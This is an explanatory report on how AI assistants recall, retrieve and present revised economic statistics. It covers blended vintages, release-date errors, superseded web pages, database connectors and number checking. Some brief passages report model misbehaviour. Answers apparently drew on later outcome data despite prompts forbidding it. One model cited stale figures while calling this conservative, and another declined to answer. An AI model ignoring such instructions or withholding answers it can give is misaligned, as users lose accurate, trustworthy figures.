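The wording of the question moved the answer in the right direction, but not far enough. Suppose a model with these weights had learned that growth in one quarter was first estimated at 3.4 percent and later revised to 4.3. On average, it would answer 3.9 when asked for the revised figure and 3.7 when asked for the first estimate. No statistical office published either number. A reader who subtracted them would think the revision was 0.2 points, when it was 0.9. The gap between this model's two answers is always about a quarter of the true revision, so the model makes official figures look much more stable than they are.

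The model clearly blends the estimates, but the exact proportions are uncertain. The standard errors are about 0.07, so when the model was asked for the revised figure, the weight on the first estimate could plausibly be anything from 0.28 to 0.54. The formula describes a tendency over 40 years and can't predict the model's answer for a particular quarter, since it is off by about 1.4 points in a typical one.

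Forcing the weights to add up to one hides another error, which is that the model's answers tend towards the middle. When Crane and colleagues dropped that condition, the weights for the revised figure added up to only 0.86, with a constant of 0.82. For a quarter in which both published figures were −2 percent, the fitted answer is therefore about −0.9 percent, less than half of the published decline.

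The researchers ran this regression only for US GDP growth. Payrolls, poverty counts and other countries' GDP may behave differently.

### Errors by decade

The same experiment covered inflation, unemployment and industrial production. The table gives the root mean squared error (the square root of the average squared error) in percentage points. The growth rates of GDP and industrial production are annualised.

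| Decade | GDP growth, revised | GDP growth, first estimate | Inflation | Unemployment rate | Industrial production growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1940s | 4.37 | | 1.41 | 0.67 | 14.66 |
| 1950s | 3.68 | | 1.46 | 0.36 | 13.45 |
| 1960s | 3.12 | 1.62 | 0.38 | 0.11 | 7.41 |
| 1970s | 3.54 | 3.11 | 1.19 | 0.27 | 7.59 |
| 1980s | 2.36 | 2.55 | 0.91 | 0.12 | 5.25 |
| 1990s | 1.12 | 1.36 | 0.23 | 0.08 | 3.74 |
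| 2000s | 1.28 | 1.09 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 2.77 |
| 2010s | 1.07 | 0.55 | 0.15 | 0.07 | 2.60 |

The model's answers were within a tenth of a point for the unemployment rate of the 2010s but missed revised GDP growth by about a full point, which is close to the size of a typical revision. The table shows averages of repeated answers. A single answer would be somewhat less accurate, because answers about the same quarter varied with a standard deviation of almost 0.8 points, and averaging removes most of that variation.

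Volatility probably explains the contrast at least as much as the frequency of revisions does. Agyekum and Obese count an average of 10.3 revisions for each GDP observation, some of them changes of base year, and only 1.9 for the unemployment rate. But the consumer price index is also revised often, by small amounts, and the model recalled inflation well. Unemployment moves slowly, so a model that roughly recalls a neighbouring quarter's figure will still be nearly right. Volatility may also explain part of the improvement over time, since the economy was more volatile in the early decades.

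For the 2010s, the model's error for first estimates was half its error for revised figures. Crane and colleagues suggest that online news, which concentrates on first estimates, may have skewed the training data toward them.

For most of the series, the model's errors roughly doubled over the year before its training cutoff, possibly because books and academic papers about a quarter appear only months or years later. An assistant without search is therefore least accurate about the quarters that the statistical office is still revising, and it may not warn the user. The model gave figures for quarters up to 2027, but the prompt had told it to estimate when unsure, and an ordinary user might have got a refusal or a warning instead.

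### Why undated text could produce a blend

A language model learns by predicting the next word of a text. Its training data might contain hundreds of sentences that give economic growth in some quarter as 3.4 percent, and hundreds more, written later, that give it as 4.3 percent. Many of these sentences have no date, or the date appears far from the number. The model therefore learns to give both numbers some probability as endings to the same sentence.

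The word "revised" in a question should make an assistant more likely to answer 4.3, but only if the texts containing 4.3 also use that word. An economic history written ten years later will give the number without calling it revised. An article announcing the first estimate for one quarter often mentions a revision to the previous quarter, so "revised" can appear next to a first estimate.

Crane and colleagues offer missing dates as an explanation but do not test it. Their averages could also fit two different kinds of mistake. Six answers of 4.3 and four of 3.4 average 3.9, and so do ten answers of 3.9. In the first case, the model gives real but mislabelled figures that a user could trace to a release, while in the second it gives figures that were never published.

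Some models may not have memorized enough to blend anything. *Reading or Remembering?* (November 2026) used ChronoGPT, a series of models with successive training cutoffs, to compare GDP outcomes that could have been in each model's training data with outcomes that could not. Memorization should have made the first group easier to predict, but the study found no statistically significant difference. The ChronoGPT models are far smaller than commercial assistants, so the result is weak evidence about those assistants.

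### Release dates and hindsight

An assistant also has to know which revisions have already been published. Crane and colleagues told Claude 3.5 Sonnet that it was 5 p.m. on a given day and asked for the latest month with available data. They repeated the test ten times for each of 13 monthly US indicators on every day of a 60-week period from January 2014.

The model did well on any single indicator. On fewer than 7 percent of days did more than half of its answers cite data that had not yet been published. But the mistakes fell on different days for different indicators, so on 20.2 percent of days the model got at least one of the 13 wrong in this way. Many of the errors look reasonable. For example, the model dated the release of the December 2014 jobs report to 2 January 2015, but the Bureau of Labor Statistics published it unusually late, on 9 January.

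The opposite error, citing an old month after a new release, was more common. The model sometimes explained that it was being conservative. When told to treat both errors as equally bad, it gave better answers on construction spending but worse ones on consumer prices. The instruction changed how often the model answered too early or too late, but didn't improve its poor knowledge of release dates.

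Its GDP answers also seem to have drawn on information about the following quarter, even when the prompt forbade this. The test uses the next quarter's surprise, which is actual growth minus what professional forecasters had expected. Nobody could have known this surprise in advance, so it should be unrelated to the model's errors about the current quarter. From 1990 to 2024, excluding 2020 and controlling for published and expected growth, a surprise of one percentage point was associated with an answer 0.16 points higher. The link disappears without the controls, and Crane and colleagues call the evidence preliminary.

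In *The Memorization Problem*, Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu (2025) told GPT-4o, an OpenAI model with an October 2023 cutoff, to ignore everything after 2010, then asked whether GDP growth in a quarter would exceed 2.5 percent. It was right 97.6 percent of the time for quarters before the pretended cutoff and 98.0 percent for quarters after it. For quarters after its real cutoff, it was right 40 percent of the time.

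Lopez-Lira and colleagues also found that GPT-4o could recall precise quarterly growth figures, which is hard to reconcile with the errors of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Asking whether growth exceeded a threshold is an easier test than asking for a number, but typical errors of a full percentage point would have misclassified many more than 2 percent of quarters. The models or the prompts must have differed in some important way, as Crane and colleagues suggest. The weights of 0.59 and 0.41 therefore describe one model and shouldn't serve as general constants.

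Later models still had trouble with pretended dates. In *Fake Date Tests* (March 2026), Eliseev and Seleznev gave models a few economic statistics, a date and an instruction to use no knowledge from after an earlier cutoff. One prompt set the date at May 2005 and the cutoff at May 2002 and asked for the US interest rate a year ahead. They then changed only the date, to one long after the model's release. A model that obeyed the instruction should make the same forecast both times, but none of the tested models did. The test is a little too strict, because a careful forecaster might trust knowledge from 2002 less in a distant future year than in 2005. Even so, it gives no reason to think the instruction works.

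This matters for any question about what people knew at the time. If someone asks whether a central bank's decision made sense given the data it had, an assistant working from memory may judge the decision by figures published years later. Tests on past data can hide the problem, because a model that has already seen the outcomes can appear to forecast them well. *ChatMacro* (Alam, Boyle and colleagues, 2026) found that ChatGPT's inflation forecasts compared well with standard methods in simulations of the past, but that its real-time forecasts were mostly inaccurate and stale.

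### Looking the figure up

Search should solve the memory problem, but two tests show how an assistant can still go wrong. The IMF ran one of them, which Tebrake, Boukherouaa and colleagues (2026), in *StatGPT*, published in March 2026. They asked for a table of growth rates for the G7 countries from 2018 to 2025, taken from the latest *World Economic Outlook*, the IMF's main forecasting report. The blog Conversable Economist gives the results for ChatGPT:

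| Set-up | Requests | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated in one conversation | 10 | 34% |
| Each in a new conversation | 10 | 17% |
| Repeated in one conversation, with the publication loaded | 5 | 14% |

The blog does not give the ChatGPT version or define "correct". If only fully correct tables had counted, the score would be a multiple of 10 percent for ten requests and of 20 percent for five. The reported percentages don't fit this pattern, so the IMF probably scored smaller units, most likely the 56 individual growth rates in each table (seven countries times eight years).

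The evidence that the three set-ups differ is weaker than the evidence that scores are low. A model tends to repeat a table it has already given in the same conversation, so ten requests in one conversation may amount to little more than one trial. The surprising fall to 14 percent with the right document loaded comes from only five requests in a single conversation, but it does show that an assistant given a long publication won't necessarily read the right cell.

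The scores also don't show how many wrong figures came from an older issue of the *Outlook* and how many had no source. *Why the official statistics community needs StatGPT* (Tebrake, 2025), a set of slides from May 2025, describes a chatbot that put a country's government debt at 117.1 percent of GDP. The October 2024 *Outlook* had 123.256 for gross debt and 97.594 for net debt, so the answer fitted neither definition. The IMF has an interest in the result because it is building StatGPT, a tool that answers such questions with database queries, but its test is simple enough for anyone to repeat.

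The other test traced one wrong answer to a superseded page. On 4 and 5 June 2025, two data scientists asked several assistants and search tools for the UK's quarterly GDP growth in 1973. The Market Research Society's *Inaccuracies of Generative AI based Search tools for extracting data* (2025) compares the answers with the current figures from the ONS, the UK's statistical office.

| Growth in 1973 (%) | Q1 | Q2 | Q3 | Q4 |
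|---|---|---|---|---|
| ONS, current page | 4.9 | 0.2 | −0.9 | −0.4 |
| Gemini | 4.9 | 0.2 | −0.9 | −0.4 |
| ChatGPT | 5.0 | 0.1 | −0.9 | −0.4 |
| Microsoft Copilot, first attempt | 5.3 | 0.5 | −0.7 | −0.1 |
| Perplexity | 1.7 | 2.2 | 1.2 | 0.7 |
| Summary on Google's search page | 9.6 | 6.5 | 3.4 or 5.8 | 13.2 or 3.7 |

ChatGPT had found an ONS page on which the data stopped in 2018. Its address differed from the current page's only in the last part, and the ONS had since revised the first two quarters by a tenth of a point each. So ChatGPT gave an outdated official figure without saying it was outdated. The difference is trivial in this case, but the same mistake with US job growth in 2025 would give 584,000 instead of the revised 116,000.

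Google's summary seems to have made a different error, probably giving growth over a year when the question asked for growth over a quarter. The four current ONS rates compound to 3.7 percent, one of the two values the summary gave for the fourth quarter.

Jaan Nellis, one of the two data scientists, told Research Live that the errors came mainly from search algorithms choosing old pages. That explanation fits ChatGPT and perhaps Copilot, which got everything right on its second attempt, but not Perplexity, whose numbers resemble no vintage in the report, or Meta's Llama, which ran without search and gave four different answers to the same question. Claude opened the right page but looked at the annual figures and declined to answer. One question about one year can't establish how common each error is, and the products were changing quickly. When the testers tried again in September, Google's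 chatbot and search summary at least agreed with each other.

Other evaluations from 2026 also found that assistants have trouble retrieving and analysing data. Tyagi, Blagg and Gutierrez of the Urban Institute, a US research organisation, found that models explained concepts in education and workforce statistics well but were much worse at retrieving specific numbers, such as enrolment at one school. In *Trusting your LLM*, Dotter and Shao (2026) set models 35 tasks on data from a large US household survey. Models that could run code on the data were much more accurate than those that could only reason, which made large errors. Neither evaluation covered revisions, but usually only a footnote or status label shows that a figure has been revised. America's DataHub, in a project on whether US federal statistics are ready for AI, reports that AI systems frequently miss context in footnotes,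 metadata and documentation.

### When the documents disagree

A search for a revised figure will often return several values. *DRAGged into Conflicts* (Cattan, Jacovi and colleagues, June 2025) studies how models deal with such disagreements in general, using a benchmark of 458 questions, most of them with about ten web pages from Google Search. Human annotators read the pages and labelled the type of conflict, if any. Each type calls for a different answer. The last column of the table applies the types to cases from official statistics, which the benchmark did not include.

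| Type | Questions | What the answer should do | Statistical case |
|---|---|---|---|
| No conflict | 161 | Answer directly | Two articles quote the same release |
| Complementary information | 115 | Combine the answers without presenting a debate | 159.3 million jobs and 163.6 million people in work |
| Conflicting opinions or findings | 115 | Summarise the views neutrally | India's growth after 2011 |
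| Outdated information | 62 | Prefer the newest, and mention the older if useful | US job growth in 2025 |
| Misinformation | 5 | Disregard the false source | Argentina's official inflation, 2007–2015 |

The models' answers were generally accurate and agreed with the pages, but they often didn't suit the type of conflict. For instance, a model might present an outdated number as one side of a debate. Prompting the models to reason about the conflict before answering helped substantially, though Cattan and colleagues still saw much room for improvement.

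Revised statistics are probably harder than the outdated facts in the benchmark. One benchmark question is how many countries have recognised same-sex marriage. That number changes when countries change their laws, and a page that gives the count "by 2022" is recognisably out of date. But when a statistical office revises job growth for 2025, the old and new pages both refer to "2025", so an assistant can tell which is newer only from the publication date. The newest page isn't always the right one either, because a question about what the office first reported requires the older page.

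### What newer systems get right

Assistants with search have become good at finding new facts. Between 9 and 22 February 2026, Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026) put 2,100 questions about same-day BBC News reports to six commercial chatbots, including GPT-5, Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Gemini 3 Pro. The best scored over 90 percent on multiple-choice questions about events reported hours earlier.

Stanford HAI's *Reading Today's Headlines Through AI*, the researchers' summary of their study, reports that AI assistants' accuracy fell sharply when a question contained a slightly false premise. Outdated statistics tend to reach an assistant as premises like these. Someone who asks why the United States added 584,000 jobs in 2025 is repeating a figure that was once official, and an assistant that accepts it will explain growth that mostly disappeared in the revision. The study did not test questions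 based on outdated statistics, so it is unclear whether assistants would catch the error.

The most relevant recent evidence is encouraging but narrow. *Can LLMs Take the Pulse of the Economy?* (August 2026) tracked the estimates that a model with web search made of US indicators before and after their release. Its estimates of the March unemployment rate stayed between 4.40 and 4.45 percent until the official figure came out, then moved to 4.30. Its estimates of first-quarter GDP growth were between 2.1 and 2.3 percent, then moved to the published 2.0. The study concludes that the system reliably reads an official value once it is available. However, the Bureau of Economic Analysis has since revised the 2.0, most recently to 2.5 percent on 30 September. Dropping a first estimate months later, when hundreds of articles still repeat it, is harder than picking it up on the day of release.

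Nobody seems to have published a test of late-2026 models with search on revised statistics. The blending of vintages has been shown only in Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model answering from memory, and the error with the superseded ONS page only in ChatGPT as of June 2025. The results on conflicting documents also date from mid-2025. The IMF's low scores are more recent, but they come without a version number, so we can't tell which generation of models they apply to. The best evidence of a problem in newer models concerns pretended dates, where every model in Eliseev and Seleznev's March 2026 tests failed. It would be wrong to quote any of the older error rates as if they still applied to current assistants, or to assume that search has fixed the errors.

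## How can an assistant retrieve the right version of a figure?

To answer "How many jobs did the United States add in 2025?", an assistant has to settle six things before looking anything up. A wrong choice on any of them can produce a believable but wrong answer.

| Choice | Right choice for this question | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|
| Series | Payroll jobs | Uses the household survey and finds 2,406,000 more people in work |
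| Place | United States | Adds up state estimates, which don't match the national one |
| Unit | Change in thousands of jobs | Reads 116 as 116 jobs |
| Adjustment | Seasonally adjusted | Subtracts an adjusted level for December 2024 from an unadjusted one for December 2025 and gets +1,042,000 |
| Reference period | December 2024 to December 2025 | Starts from January 2025 and gets +164,000 |
| Vintage | Latest | Opens the January 2026 release and gets +584,000 |

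The answer is 116,000. All the wrong answers come from official data, so checking that a number has an official source would not catch them. Adding up the state figures can also mislead. The FRED Blog's *What can ALFRED do for you?* reports that state estimates for the second quarter of 2025 added up to 316,100 new jobs, while the national estimate was 449,000, because the state figures use different sampling and have larger errors.

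After making these choices, the assistant queries a database, keeps the metadata with the value it retrieves, and checks that its answer gives the same value.

### Letting the model write only the query

The IMF designed StatGPT so that the language model never supplies a number. The model turns the user's question into a structured query, a statistical agency's database runs the query, and the user sees the value it returns. Tebrake's slides describe separate components for writing queries, finding datasets and answering general questions.

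The queries follow SDMX (Statistical Data and Metadata eXchange), according to the *Market Research Society Report* by EPAM, the software company that developed StatGPT with the IMF. SDMX is a standard that statistical offices and international organisations use to exchange data. It arranges a dataset by dimensions such as frequency, country and indicator, each with its own list of codes. A query picks one code from each list, for example "annual", "Japan" and "real GDP growth", which identifies a single series.

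Tebrake and colleagues claim that StatGPT retrieves the exact published figures "every time", and the slides include a promise of "no hallucinations". Both claims are based on StatGPT's design, since a model can't invent a number that comes straight from a database. The design is a good reason to expect fewer errors than ChatGPT made in the IMF's test, but it doesn't show how accurate StatGPT is in practice. BigDATAwire's *EPAM Unveils StatGPT 2.0 Platform with IMF, Enhancing Global Data Accessibility*, a press release, mentions an evaluation on eight public datasets by more than 100 representatives of statistical organisations, but nobody seems to have published a score from it.

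The model can still choose the wrong series under this design. Tebrake's slides show 20 places where someone might look for growth and inflation figures, and 11 US indicators that might fit the request, including two consumer price indexes and three price measures related to GDP. StatGPT could also return a government's net debt to someone who wanted its gross debt.

If a model made each of the six choices correctly 97 percent of the time, and its mistakes were independent, it would get all six right only 83 percent of the time (0.97⁶), even if it never invented a number. A useful test of StatGPT would therefore score the query separately from the value. It would also have to specify a vintage, because 584,000 was an exact published figure too.

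Tebrake and colleagues suggest that people using an ordinary chatbot start with a broad prompt, then narrow their prompts to one dataset and finally to the data they want, as Conversable Economist describes. This shows the user which dataset is being used, but the model still has to copy the number correctly.

### Asking for a past vintage

FRED, the economic database of the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, gives the latest values of more than 800,000 series. ALFRED, its archive, has kept older vintages since 2006. The St. Louis Fed's *FRED® versus ALFRED®* explains that programs reach both through the same web addresses and that only the dates in the query differ. A query without those dates returns the latest values, so an assistant that omits them will get 116,000 when the user wanted the January figure, and it will see no error message.

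The dates define what St. Louis Fed's *Real-Time Periods* calls the real-time period, the days on which a value was current. This query asks for payroll levels as they stood on 31 January 2026:

```
series_id         = PAYEMS
observation_start = 2024-12-01
observation_end   = 2025-12-01
realtime_start    = 2026-01-31
realtime_end      = 2026-01-31
```

PAYEMS is FRED's code for seasonally adjusted payroll jobs. The observation dates select the reference periods, which start in December 2024 because job growth during 2025 is the December 2025 level minus the December 2024 level. To get the figures as known at the end of March, the assistant changes only the two real-time dates, setting both to 2026-03-31.

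The levels below, in thousands, come from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' releases, which are the source of ALFRED's data.

| Publication dates covered | December 2024 | December 2025 | Growth in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 January to 10 February 2026 | 158,942 | 159,526 | +584 |
| 11 February to 5 March 2026 | 158,316 | 158,497 | +181 |
| From 6 March 2026 | 158,316 | 158,432 | +116 |

"As known in March 2026" therefore has two answers, 181,000 until 5 March and 116,000 afterwards. "As known in January" is similarly ambiguous, because the bureau had not published a December figure before the 9th. An assistant can reasonably default to the last day of the month if it states that date.

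A query can also cover a range of real-time dates. A range from 31 January to 31 March returns two values for December 2024 and three for December 2025. A program that subtracts the first value listed for December 2024 from the last one for December 2025 will report a loss of 510,000 jobs. Two queries, each with a single date, are safer.

An assistant also needs to get the unit right. The FRED Blog uses September 2017, when hurricanes hit Texas and Florida, to illustrate ALFRED. The first estimate for that month showed a loss of 33,000 jobs, and later estimates showed a gain. The blog's instructions for recreating the graph include selecting "Change from Year Ago", which gives growth over twelve months instead of one. An assistant that followed them would retrieve the right series and vintage in the wrong unit.

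The earliest value in the archive isn't always a first estimate. The open-source software project nteract downloaded 25 payroll vintages from ALFRED and recorded in its log that the government shutdown prevented the release that would have contained the first estimate for October 2025. The bureau first published a figure for that month on 16 December, and it counts as the second estimate. A program that labels estimates by counting vintages would mislabel it as the first.

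An archive also keeps mistakes. On 6 January 2021, an index of economic policy uncertainty showed a 300 percent spike, which its publisher corrected the next day. If a user asks what people saw on the 6th, ALFRED should return the spike, but the assistant has to explain that it was an error.

ALFRED has gaps, too. According to The FRED Blog, vintages generally begin only when the bank adds a series to FRED, although it has filled in earlier ones for some series. New figures can also arrive late. The St. Louis Fed's *ALFRED Graph (PAYEMS)* shows an update on 6 March 2026 at 8:13 a.m. Central time, 43 minutes after the bureau's release. An assistant that answers within minutes of a release should check the statistical office first.

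The St. Louis Fed's *Legal Notices, Information and Disclaimers* prohibits using FRED services or content to develop or train AI systems, including language models. The payroll data are in the public domain, so a developer could assemble the same history from the bureau's releases. That may take manual work, because the bureau's website blocked nteract's automated requests for its spreadsheets.

### Keeping the notes with the number

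In July 2026 the OECD described how official figures now pass through a chain of systems that retrieve, interpret and summarise them. Any of these systems can drop the reference period, revision footnote, note on methods or name of the office that produced the figure, even if the value itself stays correct.

The OECD's evidence comes mostly from other fields. The OECD cites a 2025 study in which ChatGPT assessed 217 retracted research articles 30 times each and never mentioned a retraction, and an experiment in which retrieval was 90.7 percent accurate on well-structured policy text and 85.6 percent on less structured text. These results make it plausible that assistants lose revision notes, but they don't show how often this happens with official statistics.

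SDMX can carry such a note in the data by attaching a status code to each value. Its *Code list for Observation Status* (2025) defines 23 codes. This table gives examples of where some of them would fit, though a database may not use them.

| Code | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A | Normal value | A figure with no special qualification |
| P | Provisional: the office almost certainly expects to revise it | US payroll jobs for the latest month |
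| E | Estimated, for instance from incomplete data | An early GDP figure based on partial sources |
| B | Break: different method or content from the preceding value | US household employment in January 2026 |
| F | Forecast | GDP growth for next year |

A missing status code can make a provisional figure look settled. If a database treats the status as optional and leaves it empty, the standard allows users to assume A, "normal", which usually implies that the office doesn't expect a dramatic revision. Nobody seems to have counted how many databases fill in the codes, so an assistant should treat an empty field as unknown. The November 2025 version of the list added a code for unknown status, but it helps only if data providers use it.

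An assistant can also miss a break code that the database has recorded correctly. If someone asks how US household employment changed from June 2025 to June 2026, and the assistant requests only those two months, it won't receive the code attached to January 2026. It has to request the whole period and check it for breaks.

One code may not be enough. According to SDMX's description of the field, several events can affect a value, such as a change of method in a figure that is also an estimate. If a database stores only E (estimated) for that value, users can't tell from the code that the method changed.

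A figure can still change after its "provisional" mark is correctly removed. The Bureau of Labor Statistics marks recent payroll figures with "(p)". The November 2025 figure had this mark in the January release but not in the February release. The next benchmark revision, in February 2027, can still change it. An assistant therefore needs the office's revision schedule as well as the mark.

The simplest protection is to keep the value and its notes in one record until the assistant has written its answer. For the March payroll total, the record would contain both December levels, the unit, the seasonal adjustment, the vintage of 6 March 2026 and the date of the next benchmark. The assistant then has every note and can choose to leave out any that don't matter to the question.

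### Connectors to official databases

A connector gives an assistant a ready-made way to query a database. Many use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for linking language models to outside tools. India's statistics ministry has deployed an MCP server for its national data platform, according to *Generative AI in Questionnaire Development* (2026). Google's Data Commons, which combines public datasets from many organisations, also has an MCP server.

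An assistant with access to official data can still retrieve the wrong version of a figure. The Indian ministry's connector would need to return a publication date with each value, because the base year alone doesn't identify the version. Data Commons' usual query specifies a variable, a place and a date, but that date is the reference period, the time the figure describes. An assistant can't use a connector that accepts only a reference period to request what an office had published by last January.

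Some third-party connectors accept a vintage. Microsoft's *Federal Reserve Economic Data (Independent Publisher) (Preview)* documents a FRED connector with fields for the real-time dates. Another tool, *econ.fred-vintage*, takes a series and an "as of" date, returns the values as they stood on that date and lists the dates on which the series changed. The assistant can omit the date in both tools, and *econ.fred-vintage* then returns the current values. A safer connector would require the date, or at least return the vintage with every value.

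An assistant can retrieve the correct figures and still compare them wrongly. The description of *econ.fred-vintage* gives GDP for the first quarter of 2020 as an example of a figure "first reported far lower" than today's. For real GDP, much of that gap probably comes from the change of base year in 2023, so an assistant comparing vintages also needs the base year of each one.

No published test seems to measure how often assistants retrieve the right vintage with any of these connectors. Their documentation shows only which requests are possible.

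### Checking the number in the answer

Even when every earlier step succeeds, the model may copy the value incorrectly. *Proof-Carrying Numbers (PCN)* (Solatorio, 2025) cites an experiment in which a language model received an altered drug dosage and sometimes "corrected" it to a different value. A model might make the same mistake with a revised statistic, treating 116,000 as an error because it has read 584,000 many times.

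Solatorio, who works at the World Bank, proposes checking numbers outside the model. The database supplies a set of claims, each with an identifier, an indicator, a place, a time, a value, a unit and other metadata. When the model writes a number, it attaches the identifier of the claim the number came from. The program that displays the answer then compares the number with the claim. It marks the number as verified if they match and shows a warning if they don't. A number without an identifier is left unmarked. The model can't mark a number as verified itself, because writing "verified" in the text doesn't affect the comparison.

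Developers can choose how strict the comparison is. They can require an exact match, allow rounding, accept equivalent units such as "thousand" and "K", or permit a margin if the text contains a word like "about".

The choice of rounding rule is especially important for revised figures, which often differ only slightly from the old ones. Solatorio's rule rounds both the number in the answer and the retrieved value before comparing them. The estimate of India's growth for July to September 2025 was 8.4 percent in February 2026 and is now 8.1 percent. If the rule rounds to whole numbers, both become 8, so an outdated 8.4 would pass as a match for 8.1. A better rule would round only the retrieved value, to the number of decimals in the answer. An answer of "8 percent" would then pass, but "8.4 percent" would fail.

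Solatorio proves that the checker never verifies a number without a matching claim, but an assistant can still go wrong in other ways. If the model often omits identifiers, most numbers will stay unmarked. The checker also checks only the number, not the sentence around it. For example, the payroll change for December 2025 is −17,000 in the March vintage. A strict comparison would reject the correct sentence "the economy lost 17,000 jobs" because the number in it is positive. A comparison that ignores the sign would accept that sentence, but it would also accept the incorrect "gained 17,000 jobs".

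Calculated figures need an extra step. The 116,000 is the difference between two published levels, so no claim from the database contains it. The assistant could do the subtraction in code and store the result as a new claim, linked to both levels and their vintage. The display should label it as a calculation, since the mark would otherwise suggest that the bureau published it.

The check also accepts an outdated figure if it matches an outdated claim. Solatorio's format has a field for time, but leaves the dataset's version to the general metadata. If the assistant retrieves its claim from the January release, the check will mark 584,000 as verified. Developers could prevent this by making the vintage a required field and comparing it with the date in the user's question, or with the latest release if the user gave no date.

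## What should an answer say about a revised figure?

After retrieving the right record, an assistant has to decide, based on the question, which value to report and how much of the figure's history to include.

### Matching the vintage to the question

| What the user wants to know | Vintage to use | Example | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| What happened | The latest | How many jobs did the United States add in 2025? | 116,000 |
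| What people knew at the time | The one current on that date | What did officials know about 2025 job growth at the end of January 2026? | The official estimate was 584,000 |
| Whether a past statement was accurate | The one available to the speaker, then the latest | Was a senator right to say on 20 January 2026 that the country had added nearly 600,000 jobs in 2025? | Yes by the figures of the day, but the total is now 116,000 |
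| How something changed over time | One consistent series, normally in its latest vintage | How many jobs did the United States add from March to December 2025? | 55,000 |

An answer about a past statement should give two vintages of the figure, the one published at the time and the current one, because a claim can match one and contradict the other. The hypothetical senator in the table repeated the official figure accurately, and the figure later changed. Suppose a second senator had said on the same day that the country had added fewer than 200,000 jobs. That claim would have contradicted the official estimate at the time but would fit the current one. An assistant shouldn't accuse the first senator of lying, and it shouldn't credit the second with special insight unless it knows what the claim was based on.

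Questions about decisions, such as an interest rate cut, belong in the second row even when they don't mention a date. *Communicating Data Uncertainty* (Galvão and Mitchell, 2022) cites evidence that unreliable first estimates have affected policy. The answer may also need the later figures to show how the decision turned out.

If the question doesn't indicate which vintage the user wants, the latest is the best default. Words such as "originally", "announced" or "at the time" suggest that the user wants an older one. When the wording is ambiguous, the assistant can give the latest value and add the older one in a clause, which takes the user little time to read.

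### When to mention a revision

A sensible rule is to mention that a figure might be revised only when a revision of ordinary size could change the answer to the user's question. If x is the published value, c is the value at which the answer would change, and r is the average size of past revisions, the assistant should mention revision when |x − c| ≤ r.

In October 2026, the US Bureau of Economic Analysis first estimated annualised third-quarter growth at 3.4 percent. The average revision from the first estimate to the second is about 0.5 points. If asked "Did the economy grow?", an assistant can simply say yes, because only a downward revision of at least 3.4 points would change the answer. If asked "Was growth above 3.5 percent?", it should say no but warn that the answer may change, because an upward revision of just over 0.1 points would be enough. In November the bureau raised the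 estimate to 4.3 percent, so the first answer was still correct but the second was not.

The same revision shows a weakness in the rule. In October, the growth estimate was 0.6 points below 4 percent. Under the rule, an assistant could have answered a plain "no" when asked whether growth was above 4 percent, and that answer soon turned out to be wrong. If revisions average zero and follow a normal distribution, about one in five will cross a threshold that is one average revision away, and about one in eighteen will cross a threshold twice as far away. The real risk may be higher, because extreme revisions may be more common than a normal distribution implies. Econbrowser notes that the average revision is the measure to use when one suspects such "fat tails".

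The choice of r matters even more. The 0.5 points apply to the next estimate, but someone who asks what happened usually cares about where the figure ends up. The average revision from the first estimate to the latest is 1.2 points, so an answer would need a warning for any threshold between 2.2 and 4.6 percent. The question "Did the economy grow?" would still not need one. An assistant should use the longer-run average by default and use 0.5 points only for questions about the next release.

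The question "How fast did the economy grow?" has no threshold for a revision to cross, and almost any revision would change the last digit of the answer. What the answer should say about revisions therefore depends on how precise the user needs to be. "A bit over 3 percent" may be enough for someone following the news, but someone entering 3.4 into a spreadsheet should know that it is a first estimate and that later data typically change it by about a percentage point.

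The rule also applies to revisions that have already happened. The assistant should mention the old figure if someone relying on it would reach a different conclusion. The cut from 584,000 jobs to 116,000 clearly qualifies, while a revision of UK growth in early 1973 from 5.0 to 4.9 percent almost never will. If the question itself contains the old figure, the assistant should correct that figure before explaining anything else.

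Nobody seems to have tested this rule on users. It also doesn't cover rebasing and new definitions, which an assistant should always mention when it compares values from before and after the change.

### Three answers to one question

The following answers to "How many jobs did the United States add in 2025?" are written as of December 2026. The shortest would suit a voice assistant.

> The United States added about 116,000 payroll jobs in 2025, according to the latest figures from the Bureau of Labor Statistics. The bureau first reported 584,000.

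Most people typing the question into a chat window would be better served by a short paragraph.

> The United States added about 116,000 payroll jobs in 2025, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. The bureau first reported 584,000 in January 2026. It made most of the revision in February, when it checked its employer survey against nearly complete unemployment insurance records. The total has not changed since March, but the next yearly check, in February 2027, will probably change it again.

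Someone who plans to publish the number needs more.

> The United States added about 116,000 payroll jobs between December 2024 and December 2025, seasonally adjusted, an increase of less than 0.1 percent. The figure comes from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' employer survey and dates from 6 March 2026. The bureau first reported 584,000 on 9 January. On 11 February it cut the total to 181,000, after correcting the survey to unemployment insurance records, updating its seasonal adjustment and changing how it estimates business openings and closings. On 6 March it cut the total to 116,000, after revising December from a gain of 48,000 to a loss of 17,000. The bureau will probably revise the total again in February 2027. Its preliminary estimate points to a further cut, but the last two preliminary estimates were off by 220,000 and 49,000 jobs. You can safely write that job growth in 2025 was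 very weak, but not that it was above 100,000. The figure counts jobs, so someone with two employers counts twice, and it leaves out farm workers and the self-employed.

All three answers begin with the **value** and its unit, because that is what the user asked for. The **period** can be just "2025" in a short answer. The longest answer gives both end points so that readers don't count from January 2025.

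The **publication date** lets the user check whether a newer figure exists. It has to be the date the office published the figure, not the date the assistant searched. The shortest answer uses "latest" instead, which works in conversation but becomes false if the user pastes the sentence into a document and the office then revises the figure.

The **source** should include the survey as well as the office, since the same bureau also publishes a household survey that counts people. The office matters because, as the OECD points out, people who can't see who produced a number no longer have the same basis for trusting it.

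Assistants may be most likely to omit the **reason for the change**. The UK Statistics Authority's *Effectively communicating uncertainty in GDP* warns that people who hear the word "revisions" often assume that the statistics office is correcting errors. Galvão and Mitchell's surveys of the British public suggest that suspicion is a bigger problem. Among people who saw only a standard GDP announcement, about 10 percent attributed revisions to mistakes at the Office for National Statistics (ONS), while 22 to 26 percent blamed vested interests at the ONS or in government. At least half gave the main correct reason, that more information had become available.

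When the office has made a mistake, the answer should call the change a correction. The Government Statistical Service's *Communicating quality, uncertainty and change* (2018), guidance for UK government statisticians, gives the example of a Sport England survey in which faulty software classed people who did exactly 150 minutes of physical activity as "fairly active" instead of "active".

### An answer that has to flag a break

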